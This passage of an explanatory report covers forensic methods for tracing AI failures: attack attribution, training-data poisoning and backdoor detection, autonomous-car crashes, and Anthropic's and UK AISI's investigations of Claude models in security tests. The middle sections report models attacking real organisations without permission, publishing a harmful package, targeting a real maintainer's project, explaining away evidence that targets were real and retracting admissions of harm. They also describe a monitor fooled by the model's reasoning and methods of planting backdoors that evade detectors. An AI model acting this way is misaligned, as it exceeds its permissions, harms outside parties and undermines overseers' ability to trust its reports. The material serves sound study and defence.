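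Every attack in this test also appeared in training, and all of them targeted the same undefended classifier. A network that can only choose among 17 known classes would also have to label a new attack as an old one.

An attacker who cannot obtain an army's classifier may build a substitute, make adversarial examples against it and hope that they also fool the original. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to work out from the examples what kind of model the attacker had used. They built 135 image classifiers from five basic designs, varying the filter size, the activation function and the share of weights set to zero within each design. The table shows how accurately a small network identified these three details for one design. Each detail had three options, so guessing would score 33%.

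| How the attacker made the change | From the attacked picture | From an estimate of the change | From the exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Many gradient steps | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, which looks for very small changes | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| Gradients estimated from the model's outputs | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Random search | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

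An attack that follows a model's gradients leaves traces of the model in the picture, because gradients depend on the model's weights. Random search uses only the model's outputs and leaves few traces.

Accuracy fell when the test attack differed from the training attack. A network trained on one attack worked mainly on similar ones, such as others that limit the change to each pixel. Training on four attacks together improved accuracy on every attack except random search. Examples made against robust models were also harder to trace, probably because those models have weaker gradients.

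Yao and colleagues also found that the more easily attacks transferred between two models, the harder it was to tell which model they came from. Attackers without access to an army's model would prefer attacks that transfer well, so their attacks may be among the hardest to trace.

A successful identification can help with defence. In one test, transferred attacks reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero when it had the same design details as the attacker's substitute. Changing the rule for the classifier's units raised accuracy under attack to 50.1%, and changing all three details raised it to 66.3%, with no loss of accuracy on normal pictures. The defenders did not need to know which weakness the attack exploited. But the attacker could respond by building a new substitute.

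### What could an engineer read from a recording?

Electronic intelligence is the collection and analysis of signals from an adversary's radars and jammers. Suppose a conical-scan radar loses its target, and a recording shows that a signal from the target switched on and off 30 times a second. An engineer with the radar's drawings would recognise this as the beam's rotation rate. If the bursts also came during the half of each turn when the target's echo was weak, they would point to an inverse-gain jammer, and the engineer could work out which other radars it threatened.

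The recording is useful because the engineer can compare it with a known design. Investigators of an attack on a neural network may have an even better recording. If they saved the attacked picture, they can feed it to the model again, reproduce the failure exactly and inspect every activation. But they don't have a description of what those activations are supposed to do.

Identifying the attack program does not show which weakness it exploited, because the same program could exploit a texture in one classifier and interference between features in another.

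Gong and colleagues used their restored pictures to recover heat maps of the regions the attack had affected, which is a step towards an explanation. To find the cause, investigators would also have to disable suspect components while replaying the attack, as Hufe and colleagues did with CLIP.

### Tracing an error to the training data

An adversary can poison a model by slipping altered examples into its training data, such as pictures of tanks with a small yellow square and the label "truck". A model trained on these pictures may recognise ordinary tanks but classify any tank with a yellow square as a truck. Investigators who have the training data can try to find the examples that caused the error.

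The direct approach is to remove an example, train the model again and see whether the error disappears, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on training example z with respect to the model's weights. Let H be the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. If there are n training examples, removing z changes the weights by about

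Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z)

To find the effect on a particular case t, multiply this by the gradient for that case:

change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

In an investigation, t is the misclassified picture paired with the wrong label the model gave it. If removing z from the training data would raise the loss on t, z helped cause the error.

The estimate can be checked on a model with one weight θ, whose loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². Training on 0, 0, 0 and 4 sets the weight to their average, 1. Here H is 1 and g(4) is 1 − 4 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 4 will change the weight by −0.75. The true change is −1. With 99 zeros and a single 100, the weight is also 1, but the formula predicts a change of −0.99 from removing the 100, much closer to the true change, which is still −1.

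The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training ended at the bottom of a smooth bowl, which is often untrue. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so programs have to approximate it. Also, if 500 poisoned pictures teach the same trigger, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may look harmless on its own.

Shan and colleagues addressed this kind of traceback, from a misclassification to the poisoned examples, in *Poison Forensics* (2022). One way for an investigator to do it is by elimination:

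1. Sort the training examples into groups that push the model's weights in similar directions.
2. Remove one group's effect on the model, by retraining or by a cheaper approximation.
3. If the model still makes the error as confidently as before, clear that group. Otherwise keep it as a suspect.
4. Divide the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeat.

Investigators can judge the result by its precision, the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, and its recall, the share of poisoned examples that were flagged. If a method flagged 520 pictures, including 490 of the 500 poisoned ones, its precision would be 94% and its recall 98%. The ten it missed might still be enough to keep the trigger working, so investigators would need to retrain the model and test it. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem for models that several parties train together without sharing their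 data, as allied armies might.

Researchers disagree about how well attribution works for large language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results in which a standard keyword search beat gradient-based methods on some tests and lost to them on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight in training. This is a serious problem for forensics, because the obvious repair is to remove the examples responsible for the attack.

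Attackers can use these methods too. Rosser and colleagues used influence functions to choose which training examples to alter, although their attack changed behaviour reliably only in image models. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. If an army and a supplier disagreed about whose data had poisoned a model, each might find a method that traced the poisoning to the other's data.

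### Searching a model for a backdoor

An army that buys a finished model may never see its training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI for such cases. From 2020, research teams built programs that examined trained models and estimated the probability that each contained a backdoor. The models included traffic-sign classifiers, malware detectors and language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

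Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. A backdoored model must give the attacker's chosen label to any picture that contains the trigger, whatever else the picture shows. Because that label has to cover a much wider range of features than the others, its weights in the last layer often have an unusually large sum. Other detectors are trained to recognize traces using hundreds of models that researchers know to be clean or backdoored.

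Trigger reconstruction starts with clean inputs and uses the model's gradients to search for a small pattern that makes the model output a chosen label. If one small pattern works on many inputs, the model is suspect. This takes much more computing than weight analysis, but it gives investigators a possible trigger to examine rather than only a probability.

The table compares one weight-analysis detector with the best trigger-reconstruction result that Reese and colleagues list for the same round of tests. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen corrupted model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

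| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, two designs and one dataset | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, varied designs and datasets | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The weight-based detector did no better than guessing when the object-detection models varied more. An army with one unusual model from one supplier would have few similar models from which to learn what normal weights look like. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis worked less well on larger models, and they judge trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach.

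Trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger is small and always the same. One of the programme's teams designed a way of planting backdoors that defeats gradient-based methods. In the 2024 round on language models, several detectors scored perfectly, but the backdoors in that round used fixed phrases as both triggers and responses, and nearly always worked. When the test team ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some scores fell sharply, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. An attacker may accept a trigger that works half the time if many vehicles can carry it.

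A reconstructed trigger may also differ from the one the adversary planted. In a test on corrupted traffic-sign classifiers, the team searched for small patches that changed the model's answer. On sign types with a planted trigger, 73% of the successful patches produced the wrong label that the trigger was meant to produce. Most looked similar to the original trigger, but one had the same effect as a planted colour filter. Investigators who found that patch would know what the backdoor did and could reproduce its effect, but they would look for the wrong trigger in the field.

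Investigators who know the trigger can learn something about where the backdoor operates. The test team trained simple probes on the activations of 40 corrupted language models, and the probes could usually detect an active backdoor by about the fourth of 32 layers. This narrows the search, much as the analysis of KataGo's channels did, but the team did not identify the components responsible.

Defenders can repair a compromised model, but not completely. In one competition on image classifiers, a program that corrected suspicious activations cut the triggers' success rate to 7% while keeping accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains.

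### Triggers that nobody planted

Some clean models behave as though they had backdoors because they rely on shortcuts, such as the background of a picture, which an adversary can exploit without tampering with the model. In most of the first 12 rounds of TrojAI, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In several rounds, the wrongly flagged models tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models. An army that trains its models to resist attack might therefore get more false alarms when it checks them for backdoors.

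Reese and colleagues warn in their summary that natural weaknesses make it hard to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one, but their own experiments suggest that the difference is often clear. Once the test team excluded patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none of the small patches on traffic signs worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. A very reliable trigger is therefore evidence of sabotage, but a weaker one could be natural or planted by an attacker who wanted it to look natural.

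The programme also searched for natural weaknesses in a classifier of satellite pictures that recognised about 60 kinds of place, including military facilities. For each kind, the team compared error rates between two groups of pictures, such as those from one part of the day and the rest:

z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. Scores above about 2 or below about −2 seldom arise by chance. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when the team compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all the others, and −15.5 when it compared pictures from between 30 and 60 degrees east with those from elsewhere. The classifier made fewer errors in that strip, which includes much of the Middle East, than in other places.

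The team reported the most extreme result from many possible groupings, but that selection alone is unlikely to produce scores this large. An adversary could use such results to choose where to build or when to move equipment, without altering any images. But the results do not explain the errors. The calculation assumes that time and place are independent, although satellites may photograph a region at similar hours each day, and bases differ between regions. An engineer could start to separate the effects of time and place by comparing pictures of the same base at different hours.

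## How far have investigations of real failures reached the cause?

Researchers who test forensic tools usually plant the fault themselves, so they can check whether an investigator finds it. After a real accident, investigators have no known fault to check their findings against. They also have to work out how much of the failure came from the trained model and how much from the ordinary software, instructions and people around it.

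### Two crashes

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct its software's output at each moment. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never labelled her a "pedestrian".

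The NTSB's 2019 report could explain why the changing labels were so dangerous, because people had written the rules for handling them. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it did not recognise that Herzberg was crossing in front of the car. Another rule delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, who was looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

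In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent, which did the technical review for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side one. Cruise had designed the taxi to pull over after a side collision, so it moved off. The pedestrian's legs were in a camera's view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

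Both reviews found causes that engineers could repair, mostly in the rules around the learned classifier. Neither traced the classifier's own errors to anything it had learned, such as a gap in its training images. Repairing the rules was still worthwhile, because a car that stores an object's past positions can brake for it without identifying it.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic had more to work with when it investigated failures of its Claude language models in 2026, because the models write out much of their reasoning and the company could restart them from any step of a failure. The failures happened during security tests in which Claude had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open, and Claude got into real organisations' systems.

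Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs a test, and a model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers intend. According to the report, the false instruction had led Claude to mistake the real systems for simulations. The newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic said this might mean that more advanced models behave better, but that it needed more tests to be confident.

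Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced this explanation. It added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs by four models, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when the only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

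Claude's written reasoning could mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the transcript of the worst incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the company removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, the monitor detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

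### Four kinds of evidence

Anthropic's investigators relied mainly on reading the written reasoning, but models do not write down everything that affects their answers.

The investigators also asked follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at some point, inserting a question such as whether the model was connected to the real internet, and collecting the answers. General questions often produced different answers from pointed ones, so the wording could affect the result.

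Two tools read the model's activations. The natural language autoencoder described earlier translates an activation into sentences, which can include false details. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes just before a particular word in a large collection of text. If an activation closely resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt even if it expresses none in its writing. The lens produces only a score for each word, which can be hard to interpret.

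The fourth method, resampling, tests a suspected cause directly. Investigators edit the transcript just before a harmful action and let the model continue from there many times, because its output varies from one run to the next. A language model then judges whether each continuation includes the harmful action. The effect of the edit is

effect = P(action after the edit) − P(action without the edit)

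where P is the share of continuations in which the model takes the action. When the continuation lasts several steps, another Claude model makes up the responses of the outside systems, and these may not be realistic. The earlier part of the transcript also stays in place, so a model may misbehave partly because it sees that it has already done so.

Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But resampling seems to be better evidence of a cause, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself, and comparing two versions of a transcript is less sensitive to the judging model's errors. Anthropic also has more confidence in such comparisons than in any single percentage.

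### Changing one thing and running it again

The clearest result came from Claude Opus 4.7, which encountered a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote that the company was real but attacked it anyway. It may not have taken its own statement seriously, or may have thought the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. Anthropic replayed the decision with added evidence on each point.

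| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by changing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the total by 46 percentage points. So the model's behaviour depended much more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the company was real. Its answers were consistent with this. When questioned, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. When investigators asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that its actions were not allowed. In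 the replays, it raised the question of permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

Resampling also undermined the encouraging part of the July explanation. The newest model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The name did matter, because the model never stopped when investigators replaced it with a fictional one. They also tried inserting a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, and the model always stopped.

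A low chance of stopping at any one point does not tell us how long an attack would last. Suppose the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions. Its chance of stopping within 200 actions would then be

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68

or about two in three. But if a model that continues once is likely to continue every time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

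In another replay, investigators gave the research model a command for ending the task if the test environment had failed, and promised not to penalise it for using the command. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down. Part of the cause was therefore that the test had given the model no way to end the task, which a designer can fix without changing the model.

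### What would stop Claude Mythos 5?

In the incident that most worries Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. If that belief allowed it to continue, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less likely to act.

Anthropic added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of them, much as before. Adding the evidence at an earlier point did not significantly change its actions either.

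When Anthropic instead inserted a more explicit line, stating that the system was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never used its original route to publish the package. In 22% of the replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's view of the situation could therefore affect its actions, but only when the evidence was hard to explain away.

Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The figure fell to 55% with one turn between the reminder and the decision, and to 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

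Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model keeps doing something partly because it has already been doing it. This fits the results, but instructions may also lose influence simply because newer text follows them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following the instructions with unrelated turns instead of more steps in the attack.

### Did the model know that its targets were real?

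To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model the results of each action, one at a time and without the earlier transcript. The fresh instances classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the results as real for only 1% of its actions, described them as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for 27%.

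This gap alone does not prove bias. The original model had been falsely told that there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to doubt what it saw, and the fresh instances had not read that instruction. But the instruction was present from the start, so it cannot easily explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions that it might affect real systems. By action 250 of 1,881, the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package.

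The answers also depended on who would see them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when investigators described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

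Anthropic hoped the activations would show whether the model had doubts it did not write down. The model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations indicated that something was real, although the nearby text did not. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of word positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

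Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive. The difference measured with the lens is small, and the company gives no similar control for the 19% figure. A description of a web page as real might also reflect how the page looked rather than what the model had concluded about it.

The autoencoder's descriptions of the follow-up answers are just as hard to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was rationalising. Anthropic points out that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the answer's content. The research model provided a better comparison. Signs of rationalisation appeared in ten of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target but carried on. Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalisation when the model accepted that its targets were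 real and stopped, but the first group had only ten answers with such signs.

Nobody altered the activations behind these signals to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Researchers ran this test on CLIP's attention heads and on the persona features in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's experiments show which parts of the transcript affected the model's decision, but not which internal components produced it.

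### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also checked whether the biased reasoning came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. An automated classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in about 2% later. If the rewards had directly encouraged biased reasoning, it should have become more common.

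A rarer pattern looked more like the incident. In about 0.025% of the episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these cases came from faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The websites in those tasks really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But this behaviour also became less common during training.

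Anthropic has better evidence about a possible repair. It trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, which it now considers a mistake. It chose that version partly because its developers suspected that the tasks made the model lazy and because employees found the version without them more usable.

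To measure the effect, the company took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. It then ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each and scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the copy trained on the additional tasks. This is good evidence that the training helps, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. OpenAI, for example, corrected a misaligned model with harmless examples unrelated to the fault. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, though it thinks leaving out the tasks probably contributed.

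The company's pre-release tests had not predicted the incident. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise of this kind, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. They took these actions only after concluding that the environment was fake, and in these tests they were right, so the results are limited evidence of what the models would do when they are wrong.

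### A second incident, with outside investigators

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in one of its own security tests. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs.

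*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own investigation, which used a different form of resampling. When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, the software replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. Mythos 5's summary had wrongly described real people as "personas". The researchers replaced such wording with neutral language, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, and then let the model continue in a simulation.

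With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the misleading words in its summary cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays. An explicit prohibition also had a large effect on Opus 4.7.

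These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one explicit line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. Where each team put the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent output and replayed a few turns, while AISI put its additions in a summary and let the model work for up to 50 turns. If the momentum effect is real, information in a summary should lose influence as the model works. The two teams also measured different actions, and AISI counted preparations for an attack. Neither experiment varied position alone, so this explanation is only a possibility.

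Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on other models. Of the seven models compared, six often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, and only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. It used more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and they interpret the pattern as motivated reasoning. That is plausible,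 but they compiled the list after reading the answers and already knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made bad arguments for the wrong conclusion easier to notice.

In their wider evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the six other models. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. However, the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. The results therefore do not show whether the developers had repaired the weakness or the models had recognised the test.

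AISI suspects that training favours reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but it does not have enough information about Mythos 5's training to check this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate both sets of incidents, but had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. METR did publish a review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Until METR publishes its findings, the most detailed evidence about training comes from the company that did the training.

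### What carries over to a deceived sensor?

A misbehaving language model is only partly comparable to a classifier that mistakes a tank for a truck. Mythos 5 could usually recognise signs of a real system when it saw them separately, but it went wrong in how it interpreted and acted on them during a long task. A deceived classifier may make its mistake on a single picture, with no earlier plan influencing it. An opponent may also have designed that picture to cause the error, whereas nobody set out to deceive the language model.

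Some of these methods also transfer to image classifiers better than others. An ordinary image classifier does not write out its reasoning or answer questions, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoder was built for language models. Investigators can still do the equivalent of resampling by changing part of a picture and running the classifier again. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same picture, they need only one run for each change. They also need the original picture and the exact version of the model, which may be difficult to keep in a war.

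Choosing what to change is harder with images than with text. Investigators can add a sentence telling a language model that a company has forbidden access and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged. Removing camouflage netting from a photograph also changes edges, shadows and texture, so investigators may not know which of these mattered. When researchers blacked out the ground in radar images, they likewise changed more than they intended.

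The incidents may be more relevant to a system that combines sensor reports over time, especially if a language model summarises them for a commander. Such a system might wrongly identify a convoy as hostile, then explain away later reports that it is civilian. Neither investigation tested this, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend beyond security exercises. An army could test for this failure before using the system by giving it a wrong identification followed by accurate reports and counting how often it corrected itself. Repeating the test with the same reports but no initial identification would show how much the early mistake mattered.

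## Could a military engineer use these methods in wartime?

An engineer supporting an army in the field might have much less to work with than Anthropic's investigators, who had complete transcripts, the exact models that had failed, and time to replay a decision repeatedly. The engineer might have only a few seconds of compressed video from a flight and a classifier that the supplier has updated twice since then.

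The table shows what the main methods need. All of them also need the exact version of the model that the engineer is investigating.

| Method | Original sensor data | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change part of the input and run the model again | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient-based heat map | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable suspect components | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trace the error to training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
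| Search for a planted trigger | Clean examples are enough | Yes | No |

Testing altered copies of the input requires an accurate recording of the original. A high-definition colour camera that takes 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour before compression, so a small drone would probably send back compressed video. Compression helped Nicholson and Emanuele estimate an attacker's changes, but here it could remove the failure the engineer needs to study, because the classifier may have failed on the original frame but classify the compressed copy correctly.

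The drone could instead save a few uncompressed frames whenever its classifier reports a target. That would preserve the frames that caused false alarms, but not those in which the classifier missed a target.

Physical tests are harder to repeat than digital ones. To find out whether netting, paint or the angle of the sun caused a miss, an engineer would need a similar vehicle, a copy of the disguise and an aircraft to photograph them.

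### How would anyone know about a missed target?

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a hypothetical search by US forces for a valuable enemy asset. AI systems screen photographs, radar images and intercepted radio signals because analysts have time for only a small part of the material. People then check the AI's detections, so a false alarm gets a second look but a missed target does not. The study acknowledges that this puts the defender at a disadvantage, because an adversary designs attacks on the AI to go unnoticed.

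An army could look for misses by checking pictures at random. If analysts check a share s of all pictures, and k pictures show a vehicle that the classifier missed, the chance that they check at least one of the k is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose analysts check 1% of the pictures and the classifier misses a disguised vehicle in ten pictures a day. The analysts have about a 10% chance of checking at least one of those pictures within a day, and about 50% within a week. Checking 10% of the pictures would raise the one-day chance to about 65% but take ten times the work. The analysts would also have to recognise the vehicle, which good camouflage makes difficult for people too.

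A second kind of sensor can help, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera's classifier should not affect radar. A vehicle that only one of the two sensors detects is worth a closer look.

Analysts may know that a system is failing without knowing that someone is attacking it. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that identifies speakers by their voices. It was right 82% of the time on normal Mandarin recordings. An adversarial attack, which adds static too faint for people to notice, lowered its accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static lowered it to 56%, and slightly reducing the number of sound samples per second lowered it to 32%. Poor equipment can cause similar drops in accuracy without an attack. When the researchers plotted the recordings by their main statistical differences, the cruder changes stood out from normal speech, but the adversarial recordings were much harder to distinguish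 from it.

The adversarial attack was designed for a different task, turning speech into text, so these figures may understate what an attack built for this task could do. It also failed when the researchers played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. Later attacks by other researchers did work when played aloud, mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

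### How much does the attacker need to know?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a model's details. They trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker without the model's weights used a substitute model.

| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
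|---|---|
| The exact model, including its weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network design | 10% |
| The network design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the classifier was close to useless in every case. Keeping everything secret raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an attacker with different cameras, accuracy rose only to 20%.

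The researchers warn that the results will vary between models. They suspect that the attacker's substitute model was unusually similar to the target because CIFAR-10's pictures are so uniform. An adversary who has never seen an army's infrared imagery might do much worse. The attack also changed every pixel digitally, which an enemy on the ground cannot do.

Still, the experiment suggests that an attacker can do great damage without the weights, while an engineer needs them for most of the methods that might explain the damage. The engineer could train a substitute and examine that, but disabling a component in the substitute would not show which component had failed in the real model.

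### Do the attacks work outdoors?

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns to the Jeep, each designed with full knowledge of the model it was meant to fool. In an earlier test, adding such patterns to pictures digitally had reduced detection to almost nothing in all three models they used.

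The printed versions were less effective, though at some heights they stopped a model from outlining the Jeep correctly, for instance by making it detect two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The researchers estimate that at real reconnaissance distances, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field. They conclude that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a danger to US forces than academic research implies, and that an enemy often has cheaper and better ways to hide things. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

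One of their calculations is too optimistic, though. If a pattern hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, a camera taking 30 frames a second would still detect it about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but successive frames show the same pattern from nearly the same angle, so the misses would probably come in long runs.

The finding about height also depends on the camera. A drone that flies lower or carries a sharper lens would make a small pattern visible again. The study covers only hiding because its sponsor preferred to leave decoys for later.

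The difficulty of physical attacks helps an engineer in some ways. Fewer failures will be deliberate, and a pattern the size of a football field is easy to find once someone looks for it. But a printed pattern that works only at certain heights and angles causes intermittent failures, and a single recovered frame may not show why they happen.

### Is it trivial to patch a known attack?

RAND's researchers took a lesson about speed from the Second World War. The two sides kept defeating each other's radios and radars, and an advantage went to whoever was quicker to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and field another. The researchers propose a similar cycle for AI:

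1. Detect the attack. The time this takes is "highly variable" and depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks and statistical alerts.
2. Develop a software patch, another countermeasure or new tactics, in days to weeks.
3. Deploy the change. Software updates take hours, and training personnel takes weeks.

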